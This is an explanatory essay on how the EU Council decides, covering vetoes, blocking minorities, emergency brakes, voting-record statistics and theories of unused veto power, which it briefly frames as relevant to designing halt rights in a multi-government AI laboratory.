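# Unused vetoes and consensus in the EU Council, and what they suggest for halt rights in a joint AI lab

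## How the Council decides, and what vetoes, blocking minorities and brakes are

The Council of the European Union ("the Council") is where ministers from the 27 member states adopt EU law, in most fields jointly with the elected European Parliament. Different ministers attend depending on the subject, such as farm ministers for farming and finance ministers for taxes. The European Council is a separate body where the heads of state or government meet. The Council's presidency rotates among the member states every six months, and ministers and diplomats from the country holding it chair most of the meetings. Ireland's presidency began on 1 July 2026.

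For most EU laws, a large enough majority of ministers can outvote the rest, and the outvoted states must still apply the law. Ministers seldom use that power openly. Most published results show no vote against, and governments rarely use the formal devices that would let them stop or delay a decision. Political scientists still disagree about why. The question also matters for the design of other joint bodies, including proposed AI laboratories run by several governments, because their designers must also settle who may stop which decisions.

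### From proposal to adoption

A law normally starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Council and the Parliament examine it in parallel, in up to three rounds, according to EU Monitor's *The decision-making process in the Council of the European Union*. In the Council, the text goes first to one of more than 150 working parties and committees, where officials from every member state sit. According to the Council's handbook for presidencies (Council of the EU, 2018), these officials go through the proposal article by article and try out compromises, but never vote. The chair may hold an informal poll to learn where delegations stand, and at the end lists the points on which agreement looks possible and those that need to go to a higher level.

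The higher level is Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU. It meets in two parts. The ambassadors' deputies prepare subjects such as the single market, transport and the environment, and the ambassadors themselves handle foreign affairs, finance and justice. Coreper does not vote on legal acts either, according to the Council of the EU's *How does the Council vote?*, but an ambassador may tell the presidency in advance how the minister intends to vote. If the ambassadors agree in full, the file can go to the ministers as an "A item", which they adopt without discussion and normally in a batch with others. It can also go as a "false B item", which is listed for discussion although the ambassadors have already settled it. Genuine B items are those the ministers still have to settle.

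After ministers debate a file, the president of the meeting concludes that they agree, sends the file back to Coreper, or puts it to a vote. The president can open a vote on their own initiative. A minister or the Commission may request one, but a majority of the members must back the request. The Council can also use a silence procedure, in which the presidency circulates a text with a deadline and the text passes if no member objects in time.

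A great deal therefore depends on how the chair concludes that enough states agree. *The Opacity of Consensus* (Novak 2011) examines this through 45 interviews with Council members between 2006 and 2008. Much of the counting happens outside the room. An ambassador may privately tell the presidency that his minister will oppose the text or abstain, and the presidency goes over the numbers with the Council's secretariat. In the meeting, everyone keeps count without mentioning it. The chair then puts a text forward and, if no one objects, declares it adopted. Participants say that the chair "states" the majority.

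According to Novak, the chair seeks a qualified majority, not everyone's agreement, and stops making concessions soon after finding one. A delegation that has noticed it cannot block may keep quiet. The chair can only estimate the count, because, as interviewees who had held the presidency told Novak, positions were never very clear, partly because a delegation bargains better while its support remains in doubt. These are diplomats' accounts of their own conduct under a different majority threshold, so they are better evidence of how the practice works than of how often each step occurs.

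### Qualified majority, unanimity and abstention

About 80% of EU legislation passes by qualified majority. This requires votes in favour from at least 55% of member states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population (Council of the EU, *Qualified majority*). If the proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, the share of member states required rises to 72%, or 20 states.

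A blocking minority is a group of states large enough to make either condition fail. Any 13 states can do this, because only 14 then remain in favour. Even the 13 smallest can, though together they have under 10% of the population. States with more than 35% of the population can also do it, but only if there are at least four of them. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers* explains that without this minimum, a very small number of populous states could block everything. Germany, France and Italy have 46.8% of the population on the 2026 figures, but if only those three vote against a proposal, the other 24 states can pass it.

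Large states still find blocking far easier than small ones do. *The State of Consensus in the EU* (von Ondarza and Stürzer, 2024) gives population shares of 18.7% for Germany, 15.1% for France and 0.3% for Estonia, and the gap helps to explain why smaller members fear that majority voting would let the big two dominate. Germany and France together have 33.8%, just under the blocking threshold, and the four-state minimum means they would need two partners anyway. Those partners can be small. On the 2026 populations in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025), which give Germany 18.47% and France 15.18%, Finland and Malta would be enough, with about 82,000 people to spare.

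Estonia, by contrast, would need twelve partners to block a text if none of the five largest states (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland) shared its objection. The other 22 members, Estonia included, hold only 34% of the population, which is too little to block on population. Estonia's easier route is to join three large states that already oppose the text. Its 0.3% adds almost nothing to their share of the population, but it brings them to the four members that a blocking minority based on population requires.

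The Council needs unanimity for a smaller set of matters that governments regard as sensitive. The Council of the EU's *Unanimity* lists most of foreign and security policy, new rights for EU citizens, the admission of new members, the harmonisation of indirect taxes and of social security and social protection, the EU's own revenue and long-term budget, and parts of justice policy such as family law and operational police cooperation. The Council also needs unanimity to amend a Commission proposal against the Commission's wishes, even in a field where a majority could have adopted the proposal as it stood. The Commission can therefore block amendments if a single government sides with it.

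An abstention counts against a proposal under qualified majority but not under unanimity. A qualified majority requires enough states, representing enough people, to vote in favour, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. Unanimity requires only that no state votes against. If 14 ministers vote for a text and 13 abstain, the text fails under qualified majority but passes under unanimity. A government that dislikes a foreign policy decision can therefore abstain without blocking it.

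Article 31 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* adds a more formal way to abstain. An abstaining state may declare that it will not apply the decision, while accepting that the decision commits the Union. If at least a third of the member states, with at least a third of the population, make that declaration, the decision is not adopted.

### Four ways to stop a decision

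| Stopping power | Who holds it | What it stops | Default afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto under unanimity | Any one state | The decision itself | Existing law or policy continues, or lapses if it had an end date |
| Blocking minority | Thirteen states, or at least four with over 35% of the population | Adoption by qualified majority | Existing law continues while the presidency looks for more support |
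| Emergency brake | One state, in fields that the treaties list | The majority procedure, for a time | The heads of government take up the file |
| Claim of vital interest | Any state, as far as the others respect it | The calling of a vote | Talks go on, and the majority keeps its legal power to decide |

Under unanimity, a single government can veto a measure without giving a reason. It can also use its veto to extract concessions on an unrelated matter, a practice in foreign policy that critics call the tactical veto. A veto's value depends on the default, which is what happens if the Council makes no decision. For a new law, the default is usually the existing law, which favors a state that prefers the status quo. For a measure that expires, such as sanctions that governments must renew, the default favors a state that wants the measure to end.

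Governments have sometimes deliberately changed the default outcome of a vote. *Voting in the Council of the European Union* (Van Aken, 2012) describes how they did so for trade defence measures, such as duties on goods sold below their normal price. Until 2004, a Commission proposal for such a measure needed a simple majority in favour, and abstentions frequently blocked it. That year the Council reversed the rule, against the votes of Denmark and Sweden, so that a proposal would pass unless a simple majority rejected it within a month. Opponents who could once block a proposal by abstaining now had to organise a majority against it. In 2011 governments adopted the same device, with a qualified majority, for sanctions on states that break the EU's budget rules.

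In social security, the emergency brake may be as strong as a veto. Under Article 48 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a state that believes a draft law would affect important aspects of its social security system can have the draft sent to the European Council, which suspends the majority procedure. The heads of government then have four months to return the draft to the ministers, who carry on under majority rule. If they do nothing, the draft is dropped. The European Council decides by consensus, which means that every member agrees, according to EU Monitor's *European Council decides by consensus*. Because the objecting state's leader is a member, a determined government can turn the brake into a veto, though it has to defend its objection in front of all the other leaders. When the brake is used on criminal law and the leaders fail to agree, nine or more states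 may go ahead with the law among themselves, so the objector stays out but doesn't stop the others.

Opponents who fall short of a blocking minority can together delay a vote, under a right that dates from a compromise ministers reached at Ioannina in 1994. Under its present terms, as given by the documentation centre CVCE, states with at least 55% of the population needed to block, or 55% of the number of states needed, can have the vote postponed while the Council looks for a satisfactory solution within a reasonable time. The population threshold is therefore a little over 19% (55% of 35%), which Germany and Slovakia could reach together. The majority would have to keep talking, but the two states could not use this right to defeat the proposal.

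A claim of vital interest has no such procedure behind it. It comes from the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966, a political understanding that ended a French boycott of the Council. A government says that a proposal touches something vital to the country, and the others hold back from voting. Accounts differ on how much this still counts. EU Monitor's *Council voting methods* presents it as common practice for the Council to take no decision in such a case. Novak's interviewees described it as an exception, alongside another unwritten rule that nobody should isolate a large member state against its will. They explained both by the fact that the same people will be negotiating with one another again next month. On either account, the claim works only while the other governments choose to honour it, since a presidency with a qualified majority could lawfully go ahead.

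### Why a rarely used veto is hard to interpret

Unanimity is a voting rule under which any state can stop a decision by voting against it. Consensus, in the Council, is an outcome in which the ministers adopted an act and no one recorded a vote against it. People who write about the Council often use the two terms interchangeably. Ministers can reach consensus on an act even when a majority could have passed it and several governments disliked it. Von Ondarza and Stürzer find consensus in almost 83% of public votes that needed only a qualified majority, and the share falls to 64% if abstentions also count as breaking consensus.

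A regulation can pass with 27 votes in favour, and with no government pulling a brake or claiming a vital interest, for different reasons. The Commission, or an early presidency draft, may have left out a clause because everyone knew that one government, or a group of four, would never accept it. In that case the power to block shaped the law before any vote, and a strong veto would produce a perfect record of agreement. Or a government may have detested a clause that stayed in, looked for partners to block it, found too few, and joined the majority because opposition would have changed nothing. The power to block was then worth nothing to that government. Van Aken thinks this is common once a majority has formed, except for states whose cooperation the others need to pass a law or make it work. Or no government may have objected to the clause.

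A researcher cannot tell these three cases apart from final votes alone, however many of them are unanimous, because all three explanations predict unanimous votes. If Novak is right that delegations keep their positions vague while they bargain and that most prefer not to publicise a defeat, governments hide the difference deliberately. To separate the cases, a researcher needs evidence from earlier in the process: what each government wanted at the start, who could have stopped the text under the rule that applied, and what changed in the draft before the ministers saw it.

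## What the record shows about votes, vetoes and brakes, and what it leaves out

Final votes are the easiest part of the process to count. The Council began publishing the results of votes on adopted laws in December 1993, and researchers have counted them repeatedly since. The rates of agreement they report range from 64% to over 96%, mainly because they count different things.

### Three ways to count agreement

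Suppose 26 ministers vote for a law and one abstains. Then 96% of governments have voted in favour, and because none voted against, the law has also passed by consensus in the usual sense. But a researcher who treats abstention as dissent will record the law as contested.

Consensus appears highest when measured by the share of individual votes cast with the majority. Pourebrahimi, Hosli and van Roozendaal (2023), in *Explaining Contestation*, analysed over 30,000 votes on more than 1,229 decisions taken between 2010 and 2021. László (2025), in *The ‘Culture of Consensus’ under Strain*, a master's thesis at Central European University, cites their work and a 2021 study by Pircher and Farjam for the finding that governments cast over 96% of their votes with the majority. This measure is of little use for judging how often a law divides the Council, because the figure would still be above 96%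 if one of 27 governments opposed every law.

The other two measures cover the same votes but differ by almost twenty points. Von Ondarza and Stürzer, of the German research institute SWP, collected more than 1,300 public votes from December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty entered into force, until September 2023. The consensus rate was almost 83% if only votes against count as dissent, and 64% if abstentions count too. At least one government therefore voted against in about 17% of cases. In another 19%, governments showed their discontent only by abstaining, so abstention alone was slightly more common than a vote against.

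Since abstentions count against a proposal under qualified majority, the 36% is the better measure of how often some government withheld its support. The 17% measures only how often a government was willing to go on record as an opponent.

The definition of opposition also affects which governments look like allies. Among acts that drew at least one vote against, von Ondarza and Stürzer find seven on which the majority outvoted Hungary and Poland together, one before Brexit and six after. László, who counts abstentions as opposition, finds that the two governments dissented together 22 times between 2015 and 2023 alone.

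Three other studies can be compared with SWP's figures. Novak's *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to the present day* compared 1988 with 2008, using minutes from the Council's archives for 1988. Van Aken compiled his count for 1995 to 2010 from minutes, press releases and the Council secretariat's summaries. László used a program to collect the results from the Council's online register.

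| Study | Period | Sample | What counts as dissent | Acts or votes with dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak | 1988 | About 320 acts under qualified majority | Vote against or abstention | 34 acts, or about 11%; about 14% with unnamed opponents |
| Van Aken | 1995–2010 | All definitive legislative acts, under any voting rule | Vote against or abstention | 20% on average |
| Novak | 2008 | 200 acts under qualified majority | Vote against or abstention | 30 acts, or 15% |
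| von Ondarza and Stürzer | December 2009–September 2023 | Over 1,300 public votes | Vote against only | About 17% |
| von Ondarza and Stürzer | December 2009–September 2023 | The same votes | Vote against or abstention | 36% |
| László | 2015–2023 | 784 acts under qualified majority | Vote against or abstention | 274 acts, or 35% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. Van Aken includes acts that needed unanimity, while László excludes them, about 7.4% of the total, because a single vote against would have blocked them and the register lists only adopted acts. Van Aken attributes the spread of 20% to 25% in the earlier literature to choices of this kind.

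László also credits Van Aken with a consensus rate of 90%, which is inconsistent with Van Aken's own finding that 20% of acts were contested. The 90% seems to come from a companion paper, *Institutional Change and Legislative Stability* (Van Aken 2012), which reports that 89.91% of individual votes in recorded ballots under qualified majority were in favour. That figure is a share of votes in a set of largely contested decisions, not a share of laws.

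The 1988 figure is a minimum. For about a dozen acts, the minutes recorded only that the Council had decided "by qualified majority", which meant that some states had opposed the act and did not want to be named in them. Officials from the period told Novak that the minutes were not a rigorous record of votes. The minutes almost never mentioned opponents of A items.

### Whether consensus is falling

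Recorded votes became common only in the 1980s. Jean-Louis Dewost, a legal adviser in the Council's secretariat whom Novak quotes, counted about a dozen in 1980, about forty in 1984 and close to 80 in 1986. The Single European Act of that year extended majority voting so that governments could build the single market. Even then, most laws passed without a vote. One ambassador estimated that only about forty of the 260 single market directives led to a vote.

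From 1988 to 2010, governments contested between a tenth and a fifth of acts. Hayes-Renshaw, van Aken and Wallace (2005), in *When and Why the Council of Ministers of the EU Votes Explicitly*, found fairly steady patterns from 1994 to 2004. Van Aken found the same over his longer period, although ten states joined in 2004 and two in 2007. László's figure for 2015 to 2023 is 35%, more than double the 16% he cites for the years before the Lisbon Treaty and almost the same as the 36% that Pircher and Farjam found for 2010 to 2019.

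Recorded dissent therefore rose in a single jump around 2010, but part of that jump may come from a change in which acts the researchers counted. In 2008, governments contested 30 of about 200 acts. László counted 784 acts over nine years, or about 87 a year, and governments contested about 30 of them each year. The number of contested acts hardly changed while the total more than halved.

The match may be partly luck, since the two studies don't cover quite the same categories. László includes the formal positions that the Council adopts midway through the legislative procedure, but Novak leaves them out of her 1988 count. Still, the numbers are consistent with many routine, unopposed measures having dropped out of the legislative count. That would have raised the contested share without governments disagreeing any more often.

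After the step, dissent followed no clear trend up to 2023. On SWP's narrower definition, consensus was 82% before Brexit and 85% after it. László's data led him to reject his hypothesis that the refugee crisis, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine would steadily increase contestation. Dissent peaked in the second half of 2015, the first half of 2018, the second half of 2019 and the first half of 2023, and was lower from 2020 to 2022.

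The rate for a single six-month presidency ranged from 5.6% to 71.4%. Presidencies averaged about 44 acts, and some had fewer, so a few files can change the rate a lot. Van Aken also warns against short periods because ministers tend to hurry legislation through before a new treaty or an enlargement, and votes follow the same cycle.

*EU Council* (2026), by the consultancy EUmatrix, covers votes from 2009 to 2025 and instead describes a decline in unanimous decisions. It attributes part of the earlier dissent to Britain, but finds that unanimity stayed lower after Britain left. It also finds that consensus recovered for a time during the pandemic and the early phase of the war in Ukraine, but has since weakened.

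Both accounts describe 2020 to 2022 as calm but differ on the years around it, perhaps largely because they cover different periods. EUmatrix's series runs two years past László's, so a fall in 2024 and 2025 would not appear in his data. The EUmatrix series also begins in 2009, so it may include the step change that came with the Lisbon Treaty. EUmatrix, which sells vote tracking to clients, does not quantify the decline in its commentary or explain whether an abstention makes a vote non-unanimous.

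The Council of the EU's *Results of public votes* lists each act with its date and meeting, but it records how each state voted in separate notes and gives no overall rate. According to Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues, in *Documentation European Union Council Monitor*, the Council has also stopped updating the portal where it once released the votes as a table. Anyone who wants a rate must therefore collect the notes one by one. SWP's monitor had gathered 1,635 votes by 18 July 2025.

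The official notes show that the volume of votes has held up. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2025), dated 11 December, has the running number 72, and its *Voting result* (2026), dated 11 May, has 30. László and SWP each made a separate count from the Council's register and got 35% and 36%, which is good evidence that both counted correctly. No separate count confirms EUmatrix's reading for the period after 2023. The safest conclusion is that dissent rose once, around 2010, and then fluctuated until 2023. A further rise since then is possible but unproven.

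Average consensus has stayed flat, but the subjects of dispute have changed. On SWP's narrower measure, consensus after Brexit rose from 85% to 93% in finance and from 67% to 100% in institutional affairs, while it fell from 80% to 70% in justice and home affairs and from 70% to 58% in environment. László, counting abstentions, finds that governments contested nearly two-thirds of acts in environment and in employment and social policy. Between 1995 and 2010, agriculture, trade, the internal market and fisheries together accounted for 64% of the contestation that Van Aken recorded.

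States that dissent now do so alone less often than they did before 2004. According to Van Aken, a single state dissented in 59.2% of contested acts between 1995 and the enlargement of May 2004, and in 41.1% from then until 2010. László puts the share at 54% for 2015 to 2023, though joint dissent became more common after 2017. He suggests that some of these groups may have been trying to build a blocking minority. If so, most fell well short, since even in environment and social policy, where opposition was broadest, an average of about three states dissented together.

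### Who ends up in the minority

Until it left the EU, Britain lost more votes than any other member state. Von Ondarza and Stürzer find that the majority outvoted it 167 times, in 16% of the public votes held while it was a member. The majority outvoted France five times from 2010 to 2023. Before Brexit, Austria, Germany and the Netherlands lost most often after Britain. Since then Hungary has lost most often, with Poland and Bulgaria close behind, although Hungary's lead is smaller than Britain's was.

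The states that dissented most have changed over time. In 1988 Spain opposed or abstained on 12 acts, more than any other state. It had joined two years before, and its objections were mainly about fisheries. Germany was then among the states that dissented least, but from 1995 to 2004 it dissented on 23.6% of all contested acts, the highest share of any member. After the 2004 enlargement Germany's share fell to 15.3%, while Britain's rose from 18.2% to 25.9%.

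Von Ondarza and Stürzer conclude that the Council has no structural minority, meaning a state or group that loses regularly across many fields. Their data support this for Hungary and Poland, whose defeats cluster in a few areas, such as environmental policy or justice and home affairs. Votes that four or more states lose are rare. The majority never outvoted all four members of the Visegrád group (Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia) at once. It outvoted Germany and France together for the first time in March 2024, on a directive about people who work through online platforms.

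A state's place in the ranking also depends on its own parliament. Members of parliament in Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden control how their ministers vote, so a minister who has opposed a text in private must usually oppose it in public too. Van Aken ranks these three just behind Germany and Britain for 1995 to 2010. Their ministers may well have disagreed with the majority no more often than Belgian ministers, for example, but had less freedom to drop their objections.

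### How often governments have pulled a brake

Nobody keeps a full official count of how often the brakes are used, and the existing counts come mostly from newspapers and people's memories. The best documented brake is the Ioannina mechanism, which originally applied when states with 23 to 25 of the Council's 87 weighted votes opposed a text. Blocking a text then took 26 votes.

European Voice, a Brussels weekly, reported in October 1995 that governments had invoked it "for the first time" at that week's meeting of farm ministers. *The reform treaty*, an article written while governments were negotiating what became the Lisbon Treaty, lists two failed attempts. Spain made one, which the other governments rejected, and Douglas Hogg, the British farm minister, made the other at the height of the mad cow crisis. The German broadcaster DW cites experts who knew of only one attempt, which failed.

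The 1995 case may well be the Spanish one, since the crisis over British beef came to a head only in 1996. If it is, there were two attempts, and otherwise there were three. Both attempts with a known outcome failed.

There is no reliable count of how often states have invoked the version in force since 2014. Asked in the British Parliament, Lidington, then Europe minister, said the government kept no central record of when or why states had invoked the mechanism (*EU Law*, 2015). Despite the device's poor record of success, Poland campaigned during the Lisbon negotiations to make it legally binding, according to DW, and argued that the "reasonable time" allowed for further talks should mean two years.

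Uses of the three Lisbon brakes are even harder to count. The previous section covered the brakes on criminal law and social security. The third applies to foreign policy, in the few areas where the Council may decide by majority. A government can stop a vote by citing vital reasons of national policy, and the others can then vote by qualified majority to send the matter to the heads of government. Von Ondarza and Stürzer recommend this design as a model for other fields, but they mention no case in which a government has used it, which is only weak evidence that none has.

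The voting register can't supply the missing counts. If a state used the social security brake and the heads of government let the draft lapse, ministers would never vote on it. If the leaders sent the draft back and ministers then adopted it, the register would show it like any other law. The European Council's papers would be a better source for referrals, but a minister who threatened to refer a draft and got it changed that way might leave no written record.

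Zero uses would also mean different things for different brakes. A state can use the foreign policy brake only when the Council is about to decide by majority. Most foreign policy still requires unanimity, so governments can usually veto a decision without needing the brake. Majority voting is the normal procedure in criminal law and social security, so zero uses there would be more informative.

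Governments sometimes try to stop a majority where no formal brake exists. Hungary's prime minister Viktor Orbán and his Polish counterpart Mateusz Morawiecki repeatedly tried to move the reform of EU asylum rules to the European Council, where they could have vetoed it. The other states refused, and the Council adopted its position by majority. A count limited to formal brakes would miss this attempt, as well as the informal claims of vital interest under the Luxembourg Compromise. Scholars usually put the number of such claims at about ten, although Symons (1999), a British minister, told the House of Lords that neither her government nor the Council's secretariat kept formal records of them.

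### What never reaches the register

The register of public votes mainly covers the last step of lawmaking. Since the Lisbon Treaty, the Council has had to publish its votes on legislation, but according to Bochtler and colleagues, it still does not publish most others. The unpublished votes include those on sanctions and other restrictive measures and, more important here, those on the Council's negotiating position within a legislative file. Ministers often settle their main disagreement at that stage, before the Parliament and the Council agree on a final text. By the time of the published vote, governments may have accepted a result they fought months earlier.

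Blocked texts are missing from the record too. Novak explains that when a presidency finds it lacks a qualified majority, it normally sends the text back to the ambassadors or the working party and offers further concessions, rather than calling a vote it expects to lose. Van Aken found some failed public votes under unanimity, but they made up less than 1% of his total.

László considers this only a small problem. Presidencies want to adopt as many laws as possible and know the positions well in advance, so they almost never put a losing proposal to a vote, and he concludes that the data omit few failed votes. He is probably right, and this is a fair defence if the aim is to describe the votes that ministers cast. But for studying the power to block, the rarity of votes on losing proposals makes the problem worse, because the strongest opposition keeps a text off the agenda and the published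 record excludes it.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose the Commission makes 100 proposals, ministers adopt 80, and all states support 51 of those. The published rate of full agreement is 64%. If opponents then become better at blocking and stop another 20 of the disputed proposals, ministers adopt only 60. All states still support the same 51, so the published rate rises to 85%. Governments agree on no more than before and have blocked twice as many proposals, yet the higher rate makes consensus seem to have improved.

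The voting data do not include proposals that the Commission never made, or clauses that it left out because it expected governments to block them. They also omit cases where the Council fails to act on ideas that never become formal proposals. For example, several attempts since the Lisbon Treaty to use its bridging clauses, which let governments switch a field from unanimity to majority voting without a new treaty, have failed.

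The votes in the register are also a problem, because delegations that cannot block a text often keep quiet. In a larger set of about sixty interviews between 2006 and 2010, ambassadors, secretariat staff and others told Novak how that silence becomes a recorded vote in favour. Once the chair of an ambassadors' meeting finds a qualified majority, the presidency emails the delegations and asks them to reply by a set date if they want to vote against or abstain. A government that does not reply is counted as voting in favour. The ministers then adopt the text at a later meeting without voting in the room, because officials have already entered the votes.

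A published yes may therefore mean real support, or only that a delegation let a deadline pass. Officials had acknowledged the problem long before Novak's study. In 1990 the Council's presidency told the European Parliament that any statistics on votes would be unreliable, because a state that saw a vote going against it often joined the consensus. The secretariat gave a similar explanation in 2001, eight years after the Council started publishing results.

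Writing shortly before the voting rule changed in 2014, Novak concluded that the public record understates disagreement with the laws that pass. Her interviewees, who held different roles and came from different countries, described the practice in the same way, which establishes that it exists but not how many laws it affects. Some governments on the losing side record their disagreement in another way, by attaching a formal statement to the minutes. Earlier research cited by Van Aken found that contestation rose after the 2004 enlargement only if these statements were counted. László leaves them out because some express no opposition and governments use them more in some fields than in others.

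A vote against is better evidence of what a government wanted than a vote in favour. As Van Aken argues, a minister who opposes a text risks losing influence over its content and annoying the presidency, whose help he may need when his own country takes the chair. Few ministers would take those risks without a serious objection, unless they wanted to send a signal to voters at home. Voting in favour carries no such risks, so a minister may do it even when his government has reservations.

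Before 1993, even a group of governments large enough to block a decision could go unnoticed if its members stayed silent. Novak's interviewees recalled disputes over pay rises for the EU's own staff. Enough governments opposed the increases to stop them, but the staff were threatening to strike, and the national representatives did not want the Council's work to halt. The presidency therefore announced that it had a qualified majority and asked the representatives with instructions to vote against to stay quiet. They then told their capitals that they had been outvoted. According to Novak, the publication of votes ended this practice, because a government can now check whether its representative followed instructions.

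## How a veto that is never used can change a decision

When an official deletes a clause because one government would never accept it, perhaps nobody else knows. This differs from the disputes over staff pay, where the presidency asked a blocking group to keep quiet and the people in the room knew what had happened. Political scientists have studied this kind of hidden influence since the 1930s, first through examples and later with simple mathematics.

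### Anticipated reactions

Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, called this mechanism the rule of anticipated reactions. In *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937), he argues that influence is hard to observe because it mostly changes what people do without any outward sign. His main example is Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official of the British Foreign Office. When asked in private how far public opinion affected foreign policy, Crowe could recall only one occasion, a dispute over Venezuela, when it had forced the Foreign Office to change course. His answer implied that public opinion mattered little.

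Friedrich thinks Crowe forgot that his colleagues discussed almost daily how the public or Parliament would react to one move or another. Because they usually judged this correctly, they seldom had to retreat. Friedrich's more serious example is the approach of war in 1914. Even without a vote in Parliament, Lord Grey, the foreign secretary, hesitated to make Britain's position clear because he believed that the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it was ready to fight beside France and Russia.

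Friedrich's rule is more cautious than these stories suggest, because it starts from a visible reversal. He says that where an observer finds one or more reversed decisions, the person or group behind the reversal probably influences the whole setting. By this rule, one Commission proposal withdrawn after a government threatened to block it would be evidence that similar threats shape many other proposals. If nobody could find such a case in some field of EU law, the rule would give no reason either to believe in hidden influence there or to rule it out.

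### Power without any objections

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, of Bryn Mawr College, examined the harder case, with no reversals to observe. They criticized Robert Dahl's study of who held power in New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl looked at concrete decisions and asked who had successfully started or vetoed policies. The mayor, Richard Lee, worked with a body of prominent citizens, the Citizens Action Commission, which neither initiated nor vetoed anything, so Dahl concluded that it had almost no power. But he also noted that Lee was very good at estimating what the commission would support.

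In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz reply that the same record could mean the commission was so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would want to fight. Both readings fit the facts Dahl reported. But Dahl's method has the advantage that its claims about power can be tested against evidence. Without some such test, a researcher could attribute hidden power to any silent committee, and nobody could prove otherwise.

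Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, try to answer this objection. They use "nondecision-making" to describe situations where a community's dominant values, accepted rules and power relations keep a grievance from ever becoming an issue. They concede that nobody can observe a decision that did not happen, but argue that a researcher can observe the grievance and whatever keeps people from raising it. Their example comes from a study of a small American town under the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators had basic complaints, but they knew that rural values prevailed, that few of the town's leaders were professionals, and that the town traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote. They kept their complaints to themselves, so a researcher could not have detected the problem from the town's votes.

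In principle, researchers can test a claim about hidden blocking power, but only by finding someone who wanted something and learning why they didn't ask for it.

Bachrach and Baratz also hold that one party has power over another only if the two want different things and the second gives way for fear of losing something it values more. If a government persuades the Commission that a clause is a bad idea and the Commission drops it, the government has exercised no power in this sense. A researcher who sees only the drafts before and after the change can't tell whether the Commission was persuaded or afraid.

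The proposer's success rate is no better a guide to power. A president who sends Congress only bills it will like may see them all pass, but Bachrach and Baratz deny that this gives him power over Congress. *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?* (König and Junge, 2009) reports that the Council had adopted more than 90% of Commission proposals throughout recent decades. That could mean that governments follow the Commission's lead or, as with the president, that the Commission is careful about what it sends them.

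On this view, a government that has to carry out a threat has already failed in one respect, because the threat did not change the other side's behaviour. Launching a nuclear missile would likewise mean that deterrence had failed. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of President Truman, who dismissed General MacArthur in 1951 after failing to stop him from publicly criticising American policy in Korea. They add that carrying out a threat once can make later threats more believable, while repeated threats gradually lose their force if they are never carried out. A veto can therefore go unused for years and still affect decisions, as long as its holder does not keep threatening to use it and then back down.

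### The proposer's best offer

These accounts explain why a proposer would adjust a text but not by how much. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) show how to work this out in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, a study of American local budgets. In their model, an official, such as a school superintendent, puts a budget to the voters, who can approve or reject it but can't propose their own. If they reject it, a fall-back that the official does not control takes effect, such as last year's spending or no spending at all. The official wants the largest possible budget and so asks for the most that a majority will prefer to the fall-back.

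Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, apply the same reasoning to the American president. Congress proposes a bill, the president signs or vetoes it, and each side prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal. (Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber, a complication that has no counterpart under unanimity in the Council.)

The same steps apply to an EU law. Suppose the strictness of an environmental rule ranges from 0 to 100. The existing law, and so the default, is at 20. The Commission wants 80. One government with a veto wants 35, and every other government wants more than 35.

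The government with the veto compares each proposal with the default. The default of 20 is 15 points below the 35 it wants, so it will accept anything from 20 to 50. In general, a veto holder who wants *p* when the default is a lower number *q* will accept anything from *q* to 2*p* − *q*. The Commission proposes 50, the point in the government's range closest to what the Commission wants. The government raises no objection, and the register shows 27 votes in favour.

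Without the veto, a qualified majority would decide. For simplicity, this example ignores the population condition and orders the states from most to least eager. The 15th state is pivotal because its vote completes the majority. If it wants 60, it is 40 points from the default and will accept anything from 20 to 100. The Commission can propose 80, its own ideal, and the proposal passes. The government that wanted 35 ends up 45 points from its ideal instead of 15. If it votes against, the register shows its dissent. If it keeps quiet, as Novak's interviewees said outvoted delegations often do, the register again shows 27 votes in favour.

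In this case the government stays silent because the majority can vote it down. *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub 1999) calls it a basic premise in many parts of political science that the formal possibility of a majority vote determines how people bargain, whether or not anyone calls one. The two rules produce laws 30 points apart but identical voting records, so measuring the veto's effect would require knowing what would have passed without it.

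If the holder wants 10 instead of 35, it accepts only proposals between 0 and 20. Everything the Commission would like to propose lies above 20. Cameron and McCarty reason that even a tiny burden of legislating will then deter the proposer, since the bill is certain to fail. The Commission proposes nothing, the law stays at 20, and no vote takes place, so the veto leaves no record in the case where it affects the law most.

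The size of these effects also depends on who writes the text. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer has a monopoly on proposals, so voters cannot hold out for the amount they most prefer. Governments in the Council, by contrast, can negotiate changes and, if unanimous, amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes. If the pivotal state wrote the final text instead of the Commission, it would choose 60, its own ideal, under majority rule and 50 if the other government had a veto. The veto would then move the law by 10 points instead of 30.

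### Several vetoes at once

Unanimity gives each of the 27 governments a veto. The political scientist George Tsebelis based a general theory of such cases on the "veto player", an actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. If the policy options are placed on a line, each veto player accepts a range of them, and a proposal can pass only if it falls inside every range.

Adding a veto player to the example may therefore make no difference. A second government that wants 60 accepts everything from 20 to 100, including everything the government that wants 35 accepts, so the Commission still proposes 50. A second government that wants 25 accepts only 20 to 30, so the Commission's best offer falls to 30. A second government that wants 15 accepts only 10 to 20. The two governments then both accept only the default of 20, so nothing can change. Under unanimity, the limit depends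 on the government least willing to accept change.

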